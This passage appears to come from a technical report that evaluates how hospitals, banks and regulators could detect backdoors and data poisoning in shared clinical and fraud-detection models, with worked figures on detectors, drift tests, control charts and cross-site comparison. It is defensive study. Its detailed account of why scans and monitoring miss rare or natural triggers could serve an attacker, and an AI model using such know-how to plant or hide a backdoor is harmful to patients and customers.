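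In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) applied Mahalanobis distance to medical images with unusual content, including pacemakers and artificial marks. They found that the best layer to examine depends on the kind of unusual content. A hospital that doesn't know the trigger therefore cannot know which layer to watch, and watching several at once would add false alarms.

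The images in that study had no connection with backdoors. A scan with a pacemaker is unusual even when the model is sound, so a large distance does not indicate an attack. A natural trigger could also fail to stand out if it is a feature that appears in many of the hospital's clean reference cases, because the activations it causes will count as normal.

Two older methods look for unusual activations in the training data instead of in new cases. Activation clustering divides the cases in each class into two groups and treats a small separate group as suspicious. The spectral method finds the direction v in which the activations of a class vary most, then gives each case the score

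s = ((a − ā) · v)²

where ā is the average for that class. Poisoned cases should have high scores.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 and on chest X-rays reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. The X-ray attack made the model classify pneumonia as normal. The paper reports averages over five runs.

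| Images | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | Poisoned images caught by clustering | Spectral AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.99 |
| X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.94 |
| X-rays | 10% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.55 |

Clustering and the spectral method both failed on CIFAR-10 when the attacker poisoned 10% of the images. Clustering probably failed because, to prevent false alarms, it ignores any group larger than 35% of its class, and poisoned images made up half of the attacker's chosen class. The spectral method does not use this rule, and Tamang has no explanation for its failure.

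Clustering raised no false alarms on 4,708 clean X-rays. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 3.5% and 3.0% of clean images in two of the five runs and none in the other three. The runs differed only in the random numbers used, so a hospital that tested its detector once could easily underestimate the false-alarm rate.

The strong X-ray results would be hard to reproduce in a federation, because both methods need the training data, which the coordinator doesn't have. Each hospital could check its own records against the shared model, but if one hospital planted the backdoor, the others would find nothing in their records and the attacker would have no reason to report its own. The check is more useful against an outsider or an employee who poisons an honest hospital's records.

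### Disagreement between models

A backdoor in the shared model may not exist in other models, so a hospital could run each scan through a second model and flag any case on which the two disagree. The second model might be an earlier version, one the hospital trained alone, or one from another vendor. This check doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, so it could also work for natural triggers. But an earlier version helps only if it predates the backdoor, and two vendors' models may share a fault if both started from the same public model.

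MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity) is a proposal for organizing such comparisons. Abtahi and colleagues adapt it to each of their eight attack scenarios. For the pneumonia detector, radiologists would review cases where the current version disagrees with the two previous versions or with other vendors' models, and look for patterns in particular groups of patients. For the federated pathology model, staff at each institution would track which local models cause the most disagreement. This would require access to the local models, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. Abtahi and colleagues describe all these proposals as theoretical and unvalidated, and have not assessed their cost or whether they would work in a clinic.

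MEDLEY's original proof of concept shows how much disagreement to expect without an attack. In *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (2025), a group of language models proposed an average of 8.5 different diagnoses per invented patient, and as many as 59 for one. The paper treats this variety as useful information about uncertainty, but most of it is noise for someone looking for a backdoor.

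Models that give yes-or-no answers disagree less, but still often. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ and make their errors independently, they disagree on this share of cases:

e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

With an error rate of 6% each, the shared model and the second model disagree on 11.3% of cases, or about 11,300 of the 100,000 scans a year in the earlier hospital example. The second model would contradict about 17 of the 18 false all-clears that the backdoor caused, but these would be hidden among thousands of ordinary disagreements. Reviewing only the scans that the shared model clears and the second model marks as diseased would reduce the number to check to about 5,600.

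Real models tend to make mistakes on the same difficult scans, which reduces disagreement. If half of each model's errors occur on the same scans, the two disagree on 6% of cases. But a model trained by one hospital alone is probably less accurate than the shared one, or the hospital would have had little reason to join. If the local model is wrong 15% of the time and the errors are independent, disagreement rises to 19%. The check is therefore most useful when a hospital compares groups of patients to find one in which the models disagree unusually often.

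### Scanning the model for a trigger

A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the attacker's output, and a small change to the input may be enough to activate it. Neural Cleanse, an early scanning method, searches for the smallest change that moves inputs into each class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the scan treats it as the attacker's target. The usual outlier score is:

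score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. If the changes for five classes have sizes of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 20, the median is 95, the distances from it are 5, 0, 5, 10 and 75, and the MAD is 5. The fifth class scores 75/7.4 = 10.1, far above the usual threshold of 2. No other class scores above 1.4.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) used a similar scan to compare pairs of classes in CIFAR-10. With a threshold of 7, it easily found all the backdoors except those from three attacks. For two of those attacks, the reconstructed changes were small for both clean and backdoored pairs. *IBD*, a paper on another detection method, also criticizes the assumption that triggers are smaller than ordinary features. The assumption fits natural triggers such as a patient's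 age poorly, because they are not small additions to the image.

Some newer scans need less access or cover other kinds of model. *Model X-ray* (2024) examines the boundaries between a model's classes using only the labels the model gives to clean images. This could suit a hospital that can only query a vendor's model, although the theorems described earlier show that no such scan can find every backdoor. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) covers models that locate objects in an image, a task similar to marking lesions on a medical image. It measures whether the mix of predicted classes on clean images has shifted, and must allow for shifts caused by some classes being more common in the data.

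Scanning has a practical advantage over a runtime detector. The coordinator or a member can scan the model once, before release, and a false alarm leads to one investigation instead of thousands of flagged cases.

### Two-class models and tables

Tajalli and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on neural networks with backdoors planted through poisoned tables, including the public card payment data. Every score was below 2, so the scan found none of the backdoors.

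Much of this failure occurs because the outlier rule can never flag a model with two classes, such as one for card payments. Two values are always equally far from their median. If the changes have sizes of 20 and 100, for example, the median is 60 and both distances are 40. The MAD is then also 40, and both classes score 1/1.4826 = 0.67. Any two different sizes give the same score. Four of the five datasets had two classes, and 11 of the 12 backdoored models trained on them scored between 0.66 and 0.68.

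This is a serious limitation, because many clinical and financial models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a tumour or a transaction is fraudulent. But the fault is in the outlier rule, and backdoors in such models may still leave a trace. A bank could instead compare the sizes with those for a model it knows to be sound.

The fifth dataset, the forest records, has more than two classes, so it is a fair test of the scan. The three backdoored models scored 0.003, 0.005 and 1.52. One of the models without a backdoor scored 1.91, higher than any of the backdoored ones.

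Beatrix, a method that looks for unusual correlations between activations, also failed on every table. Its score is a logarithm with a threshold of 2, and most models scored −0.39, the logarithm of 0.67. The same arithmetic probably caused this failure. The spectral method missed the poisoned rows in more than three-quarters of the cases, although the researchers had specified how many rows it should look for.

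Tajalli and colleagues then tried two general methods for finding unusual records, Isolation Forest and DBSCAN, which are also common in fraud detection.

| Data | Method | Poisoned rows flagged | Clean rows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Isolation Forest | 0 of 520 | 520 of 25,528 |
| Census | DBSCAN | 94 of 520 | 14,204 of 25,528 |
| Forest | Isolation Forest | 0 of 9,296 | 9,296 of 455,513 |
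| Forest | DBSCAN | 2,123 of 9,296 | 63,079 of 455,513 |

On the census data, DBSCAN flagged 56% of the clean rows but only 18% of the poisoned ones, so choosing rows at random would have worked better. On the forest data, it did slightly better than chance. These methods compare records with each other without using the model, so a poisoned record with ordinary values does not stand out.

Patient records pose a similar problem when the trigger is a pattern of missing values. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* tested whether its backdoor affected calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual death rates. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of death, about 20 of them die. The backdoor caused no noticeable change in calibration on clean records, so a hospital would not have detected it through routine calibration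 checks.

### Explanation maps

An explanation map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. The simplest kind, a saliency map, shows how strongly the output y responds to a slight change in each pixel x_i:

importance of pixel i = |∂y/∂x_i|

If the map highlights something outside the relevant organ, a radiologist might suspect a fault. *Explainability Matters* (2021) explored this idea with backdoors in a chest X-ray model.

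*Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks* (Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars, 2026) compared three types of map that highlight the parts of an image a model relies on, using backdoored models for brain MRI and skin images. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data so that the trigger would produce a false diagnosis of tumour or skin cancer. In one MRI experiment, the trigger was invisible to people and worked every time. The saliency map showed that the model relied on the background of the image. The other two maps, Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient, highlighted other areas and would have misled anyone reading them.

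The skin experiment used a natural trigger, the pen marks that doctors sometimes draw near a lesion. The attack succeeded 96% of the time, and all three maps clearly highlighted the marks. This is encouraging for detecting triggers that occupy one place in the image. A feature such as age affects the whole image, so a map has no single spot to highlight. In the other MRI experiment, which used a whole-image trigger, measurements of map quality were unstable.

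A suspicious map doesn't prove an attack either. If doctors mark suspicious lesions with pen more often than others, a model trained without tampering may learn to treat pen marks as a sign of cancer, and its map would look much the same as a backdoored model's.

Nikulins and colleagues read the maps themselves and already knew the triggers. A clinician would not know them, and in the University of Michigan trial, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline* removes human judgement from the test by planting a trigger in a known place on COVID-19 X-rays and measuring how well each map locates it. This is a fair way to compare maps, but it does not test whether a busy radiologist would notice the highlighted spot.

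Saliency maps also can't help with a case that nobody opens, so they are probably more useful before release, or once staff already suspect certain cases. In the first MRI experiment, the map showed some attention to the background even on a tumour image without the trigger, so an auditor might find a clue before any triggered case appears. The auditor would need maps from a sound model for comparison, because sound models may also respond to the background.

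### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 carries the trigger, and a detector catches 95% of triggered cases and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. A million cases include 100 with the trigger, of which the detector flags 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean cases, which is 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general:

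share of alarms that are real = qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

Here q is the share of cases with the trigger, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be real.

Most laboratory tests are too small to show whether a detector achieves this. In their best results, Gao and colleagues perfectly separated 2,000 clean images from 2,000 triggered ones. A detector that raises no false alarms in 2,000 clean cases could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.15%. At that rate, it would raise 1,500 false alarms per million cases, and only 6% of all alarms would be real.

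How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. A hospital with 100,000 scans a year would get about 1,000 false alarms, or three a day. If each alarm only means that a radiologist reads the scan, the extra work is modest and the benefit could be large. In the earlier calculation, randomly reviewing 5% of cleared scans left about 97% of wrong all-clears uncaught. If the detector sends 95% of triggered scans to radiologists and they catch 67% of the errors, 36% remain uncaught, and the radiologists read only about 1% of all scans. A bank with a million payments a day would get 10,000 false alarms a day, and each could delay a payment and annoy a customer.

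These figures assume a detection rate of 95%, which comes from tests on images. A detector performing at chance, as STRIP roughly did on time series, would catch one of the 100 triggered cases and raise the same 9,999 false alarms.

A hospital could use two checks and act only when both raise an alarm. The table gives the results per million cases, assuming each check alone has the detection and false-alarm rates above.

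| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both checks, independent | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Both checks, with a fifth of the first one's false alarms shared by the second | 90 | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| Either check, independent | almost 100 | 19,898 | 0.5% |

If the checks are independent, requiring both to go off lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%, and nearly half of the alarms are real. But two checks on the same scan are unlikely to be independent, because a pacemaker, a blurred image or a new scanner could set off both. The third row shows how much even a moderate overlap reduces the benefit.

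The checks may also miss the same attacks. In Tamang's CIFAR-10 experiment with 10% of the images poisoned, clustering and the spectral method both failed, so combining them would not have helped. Even when both work, requiring them to agree can miss poisoned images that one method would catch. In one X-ray run, clustering alone caught all 235 poisoned images without a false alarm, but only 145 of them (61.7%) were flagged by both methods.

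A hospital can run two checks on its own clean cases to measure how often both raise a false alarm on the same case, but it needs examples of a trigger to measure how often both miss it.

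## What monitoring of deployed models catches

The detectors in these experiments check each case separately. Routine monitoring tracks totals and averages over weeks or months, which can show that a model has become worse overall. A common cause is *drift*, a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to outcomes.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* both list signals that a hospital should watch. The table shows how the main signals would probably respond to a degraded model and to a backdoor whose trigger appears in one case in 1,000.

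| Signal | When available | Degraded model | Backdoor with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or missing values | Immediately | Changes only if new inputs caused the decline | Hardly changes |
| Share of cases the model flags | Immediately | Often changes | Hardly changes |
| Accuracy against later outcomes | Days to months | Falls | Falls too little to notice |
| Accuracy by group | Days to months | Falls in some or all groups | Falls sharply if a group matches the trigger |
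| Overrides by staff | Hours to days | May rise | A few more, if staff catch the errors |
| Complaints and incident reports | Days to years | May rise | A few more, which may seem unrelated |

### A drift test

A drift test compares recent inputs with older ones and needs no diagnoses. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used a test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on chest X-rays. It works as follows:

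1. Take one sample of X-rays from an earlier period and one from a recent period.
2. Turn each X-ray into a list of numbers. Kore and colleagues used 512 numbers that summarize the image, the model's 14 outputs, or both.
3. Calculate the similarity k of each pair of lists. A common measure is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical lists and near 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets the scale.
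4. Calculate MMD² = (average k within the older sample) + (average k within the recent sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples).
5. Mix all the X-rays, divide them at random into two new samples and recalculate. Repeat this many times.
6. Report drift if fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a value as large as the real one.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the older sample, 0.62 within the recent one and 0.55 between them. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If only 12 of 1,000 random divisions of the combined data reach 0.12, the difference between the samples is unlikely to be due to chance.

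A test on the input images detects changes in those images, whether or not the model still works. If a corrupted update makes the model worse while the patient population stays the same, this test will miss the problem, but a test on the model's outputs may catch it.

A backdoor has very little effect on either test. Suppose triggered cases make up a share q of the recent sample and none of the earlier one. Apart from chance variation, MMD² is then q² times what it would be if every recent case carried the trigger. If one recent case in 1,000 carries it, MMD² is a millionth of that value.

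Even this tiny signal appears only if the trigger is new. A natural trigger was already present in the older sample, so if the model has had the backdoor since its release, the older outputs contain the same kind of error and there is no change to detect.

### A control chart

A control chart tracks one number over time and sets limits on how far it should vary by chance. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* notes that radiology researchers have used such methods to watch for unusual inputs. The chart described here tracks the error rate:

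1. Measure the error rate p over a period when the model worked as intended.
2. Each month, collect n cases with known outcomes and plot the share that the model got wrong.
3. Draw limits at p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n).
4. Investigate any month outside the limits.

With a normal error rate of 5% and 1,000 labelled cases a month, the limits are 2.9% and 7.1%. A degraded model that gets 10% of cases wrong will almost certainly cross the upper limit in the first month. A backdoor that makes the model wrong on one case in 1,000 raises the expected error rate to 5.095% and the monthly chance of an alarm by only about 0.1 percentage points. Charts that add up small deviations over many months are better at detecting a lasting rise, but they don't remove the problem behind the earlier figure of 325,000 labelled cases.

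The chart also depends on the recorded outcomes being correct, and in a hospital the recorded diagnosis may come from a radiologist who saw the model's output. In the hospital network described earlier, the backdoor caused 18 false all-clears a year. Staff caught nine of them, and the chart registers those as errors. Staff accepted the other nine, which could do harm, and those patients enter the records as healthy, so the chart counts the model's answers as correct until the patients return with symptoms.

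### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

Kore and colleagues studied a real case of drift, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a model for detecting 14 findings. For each comparison, they drew 500 X-rays from each of two periods, which were usually 30 days long.

The model's average AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient with a finding above one without it, stayed nearly level through the first wave, even though the inputs had changed in a way any radiologist would have recognized. The drift test that combined images and outputs reacted to the start and end of the wave, but late.

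In simulated changes to the mix of patients, with 4,000 X-rays in each sample, replacing 5% of the recent sample with patients aged 18 to 35 set off the combined test. For patients over 65 it took 30%. For men it took 40%, and with samples of 500 X-rays the test did not detect even the largest increase. A trigger in 0.1% of cases is far below any of these levels. A small hospital that takes 20 chest X-rays a day would need 200 days to collect 4,000.

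When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for some individual findings moved more. They warn that these separate scores are very noisy and hard for staff to follow.

A hospital can also miss errors by checking a sample that doesn't match its current patients. In an example from the paper, staff review 90 alerts for men, of which 7 are false, and 10 for women, of which 2 are false, so 9% of all alerts are false. If women later make up 90% of the patients, the true share rises to about 19% (the paper gives 23%), but a monthly sample with the old mix will still show 9%. A monitoring sample that contains few of the patients affected by a backdoor would hide its errors in the same way.

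### Models in routine use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical models at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after release. All four became worse during that time, although nobody changed them.

| Model | Time until outcome known | AUC before release | AUC from month 6 | Calibration slope before release | Slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
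| Deterioration on the ward | 1–3 days | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from CT and MRI | 7–30 days | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted risks vary about as much as real ones, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. In the first six months, the AUC of the deterioration and sepsis models fell by only 0.01 while their slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86, so a hospital that watched only the AUC would have learned of the problem later.

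Missing inputs gave an even earlier warning, because the hospital could count them without waiting for outcomes. Overrides were less useful, because staff responses to alerts had no clear relation to the loss of calibration in the two models with records of those responses. The study covered only one organization and did not test whether an alarm would have led anyone to act.

These signals are better at detecting gradual decline than at detecting a backdoor. Suppose a trigger consists of 100 extra missing values in an intensive-care record with 816 cells, and one record in 1,000 contains it. The average share of missing values rises by only 0.012 percentage points, and a busy weekend could easily cause a larger increase.

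Even a model with a broad fault can remain in wide use. In 2018 Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record systems, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations found AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

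*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that using antibiotics as an input was one cause of the poor results. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a high score may tell them little. Health systems also commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. Epic released a better version in 2022, but more than 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

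Nobody sabotaged the Epic model, and its faults affected enough patients for an ordinary validation study to measure them. The case suggests that hospitals may struggle to deal with a much rarer fault. It also shows that hospitals do not always remove a model when there is evidence that it performs poorly.

### Incident reports and recalls

Errors that hospitals miss may still reach a national regulator. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied the adverse-event database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among reports from 2010 to 2023, they linked 943 to a set of 823 AI devices. A home glucose meter and a system that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of these reports, or 63%. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in its breakdown the four largest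 product types account for only 82%.

The 943 reports would be of little use for finding a backdoor. None gives the location of the event, so an analyst could not tell whether several missed diagnoses came from hospitals that share a model. The database sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, categories that Babic and colleagues consider unsuitable for drift or for poor performance in one group of patients. Both reports filed as deaths state that the device was not the cause.

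Recalls are more informative because a manufacturer has at least identified a problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance. The study groups recalls by the cause the manufacturer described and has no category for deliberate tampering, so a recall over a backdoor would probably count as a diagnostic error.

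In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 458 days from approval to recall. They found no matching public report for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, about half, in either the FDA database or safety notices from 18 European countries.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

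*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the best available figures for the United States. In a 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their record systems. Of these hospitals, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% did so for most or all. Another 18% said they did not know, although hospitals were asked to have the person who knew most about their health IT complete the survey.

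About half of the hospitals responded, and their answers were self-reported. The survey question covers anything from a daily control chart to a single check. Interviews in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that simpler monitoring is common. One informatics chief recalled that their institution had monitored nothing five years earlier, and had then started with one check a year. Another described comparing overall performance with the originally published figures at some later date.

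Manufacturers do not necessarily monitor their models after release. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare models came with a plan for post-release surveillance. Meanwhile, hospitals' use of AI continues to spread. In the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey, 55% of hospitals reported using AI to help interpret medical images, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026).

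### How banks learn of fraud

Public evidence on how banks monitor their models is scarcer, but researchers have studied how banks find out that a payment was fraudulent. Investigators check some of the payments the model flags, and the bank depends on customers to report fraud among the rest. A cardholder who disputes a payment may get the money back through a *chargeback*, which the bank can use as a fraud label. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that this label arrives late because the cardholder must first notice the payment and file a dispute.

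*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long real cards took to be blocked after their first fraud. Only 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour, and only 30% within a day. Most had been blocked after a week to ten days.

Many experiments ignore this delay and assume that a bank soon knows the truth about every payment. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues proposed a more realistic approach in 2018. According to *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022), they used both the investigators' recent findings and older payments whose labels had had time to arrive. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system with one classifier for each source:

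fraud score = w × (score from recent findings) + (1 − w) × (score from delayed labels)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much each classifier counts. The first classifier can adapt quickly to new kinds of fraud, but it learns only from payments that set off an alert. If a backdoor gives a fraudulent payment a low score, investigators don't see the payment, and the bank has to wait for a complaint to learn of the fraud.

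Complaints expose the backdoor sooner if the fraudster works quickly. In the earlier payment example, the model approved 1,800 fraudulent payments. Suppose the bank's customers normally report 1,000 frauds a day, a figure that varies by chance by about 32 (√1,000). If the fraudster makes all the payments in one day, each on a different card, and the measured delays apply, the bank will know of about 540 of them within a day, an increase too large to overlook. If he spreads them over a year, they add only five reports a day, which is well within the chance variation.

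The bank could detect the slower attack by counting only frauds the model had rated almost certainly legitimate. Suppose there are normally 20 such frauds a day, or 600 a month. The upper limit of a control chart would be 600 + 3√600, or about 673. Five extra cases a day would bring the monthly count to 750, well above the limit. The same 150 extra cases would be hard to notice among the 30,000 frauds of all kinds reported that month. A hospital could similarly count the cancers found in patients its model had cleared with high confidence.

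### Outcomes that never become known

Some labels never arrive because a bank's own decisions determine which outcomes it can observe, a problem called *selective labels*. For example, the bank sees repayment only on the loans it approves. If a backdoor makes the model refuse reliable applicants with a certain feature, the bank's accuracy figures for approved loans will be unaffected.

A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants its model rejects and see who repays. This can reveal a model that is too strict in general, but it is a weak test for a backdoor. If the model rejects 10,000 applicants a year, 50 of them because of a backdoor, and the lender approves 1% of the rejected applicants at random, it will approve on average one of the affected applicants every two years. Comparing refusal rates across groups needs no repayment data and would be more sensitive, if one of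 the groups matches the trigger.

Payments have a related problem. A fraudulent payment that is approved and never reported stays in the records as legitimate. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* notes that some customers rarely check their statements. Small thefts from these customers could therefore go uncounted.

Drift alarms are also less useful for payments than they might seem. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, note that fraud systems must adapt continually to customers' changing habits, so most changes in the inputs are innocent. They also consider it extremely difficult for outside fraudsters to poison a model, because the fraudsters' payments make up so little of the training data. A dishonest bank in a federation does not face this obstacle, since it can alter its own records or updates directly.

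### Innocent shortcuts

When monitoring finds a cluster of errors, the cause may be a shortcut that the model learned without any attack. According to Kopanitsa, Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia detector relied on features that identified the hospital rather than the disease. The detector did well in internal tests, but its performance differed greatly between hospitals.

Suppose 40% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, compared with 5% elsewhere, and its technicians place a distinctive metal marker on every image. A model can improve its training score by treating the marker as a sign of pneumonia. If another hospital with mostly healthy patients uses a different marker, the model may learn to treat that one as a sign of health and miss pneumonia there. To someone who sees only the model's inputs and outputs, this looks like a backdoor with a naturally occurring trigger.

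An investigator would first need the original training records, to check whether the feature really occurred with the diagnosis. If the model learned an innocent shortcut, the labels can all be correct. If images with the feature are labelled "healthy" but the patients' biopsies show cancer, someone or something changed the labels. A software fault could do this, so the investigator would also need logs that show who edited the records and when.

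A participant with correct records may have altered its update instead. If the participant kept its data, its software and the random numbers it used, the investigator could repeat a training round and compare the result with the update the participant sent. A large mismatch would be suspicious, though different hardware can cause small ones. This test also requires the coordinator to have kept the individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

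If retraining the model without one hospital's data removes the fault, that hospital's contribution probably caused it. This doesn't show that anyone planted the fault deliberately, because retraining would also remove an innocent shortcut that came from that hospital.

### Comparing sites

Several hospitals in a federation use the same model, so comparing their results makes it easier to locate the cause of an error. If the model performs badly on a group of patients at every site, the shared model is the likely cause. If it performs badly on that group at only one site, the cause may be a local scanner or record system, or a trigger that exists only there.

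Pooling results can also expose a fault that is too rare for any one hospital to recognize. In the earlier network, 20 ill patients a year carried the trigger. The model cleared 18, and staff caught nine of these errors. If five hospitals share these patients equally, each has four and knows of about two misses. Suppose each hospital monitors 500 groups of this size, and a sound model misses 10% of ill patients.

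| Figures used | Known misses in the affected group | Chance of at least this many with a sound model | Groups out of 500 that would look as bad by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 26 |
| All five hospitals | 9 of 20 | 0.006% | 0.03 |

The affected group would stand out clearly in figures pooled from all five hospitals, although a single hospital would have no reason to pick it out from the 26 others. Pooling works only if one of the 500 groups matches the trigger and all five hospitals record the relevant feature in the same way.

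The study by Wong and colleagues shows that such comparisons are practical. Four US health systems each analysed their own patients and pooled the results without sharing patient data. The study also shows how much a model's performance can vary without an attack. The new sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Each site had adjusted the model to its own patients, which may explain part of the difference. A gap between two hospitals is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but a change in the gap, or a gap confined to one group of patients, is more informative.

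The comparison also requires every member to monitor the model. If five-member federations were random groups of the hospitals in the 2024 survey, all five members would monitor most or all of their models in only about 7% of federations (0.58⁵). Hospitals that join research consortia probably monitor more than that, but if even one member had no outcome data, a fifth of the evidence would be missing.

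Secure aggregation could let each hospital keep its own small and possibly identifying numbers secret, because the coordinator needs only the totals, nine misses among 20 patients. But a dishonest hospital could then falsify its figures. If it reported its two misses as correct results, the total would fall to seven of 20, and about one group in 500 would have at least that many misses by chance. The coordinator could recover part of the signal by leaving out each hospital in turn, but that would require seeing each hospital's figures separately.

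## What the rules require and what follows an alarm

Monitoring and record-keeping cost money, so how much hospitals and banks do depends partly on what regulators require. The table lists the main texts in the EU and the United States. The EU AI Act names poisoning as a threat, but none of these texts prescribes a test for backdoors.

| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and security, including measures against poisoning |
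| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | In effect wait for the same dates | Monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Guidance | Changes to a device's model that the maker plans in advance |
| FDA guidance on the life cycle of AI devices | Draft of January 2025 | Design, testing and upkeep of AI devices |
| FDA request for comment | 2025, imposes no duties | How to measure performance in use |
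| US bank guidance on model risk | Revised April 2026, not enforceable | Validation, comparison with outcomes, monitoring |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | In force | Security of financial firms' computer systems in general |

### The EU AI Act

The Act's main duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not AI that detects financial fraud. Many medical devices with AI also count as high-risk, because product-safety law requires an outside body to assess them.

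According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address data and model poisoning. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder better than a dishonest member of a federation, whom the consortium has authorised to send updates. But the mention of poisoning suggests that a provider (the organization that develops the system or puts its name to it) should guard against both.

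The Act does not specify how much protection is enough. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) points out that providers must work out for themselves what words such as "suitable" and "appropriate" mean, and justify their choices. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) calls for detailed standards, and Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in the provisions. The Act's preamble, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". No state-of-the-art test reliably finds backdoors, so a provider could do everything expected of it and still release a backdoored model.

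*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates Article 15 into practical checks, including whether the system has been tested under extreme loads or on unusual cases, whether someone monitors drift, and whether the model's confidence matches its performance. A backdoored model whose trigger is rare could pass all three of these checks.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. A provider can report a missed diagnosis only if it learns of the case and connects it with the model. With a backdoor, making that connection is the step most likely to fail.

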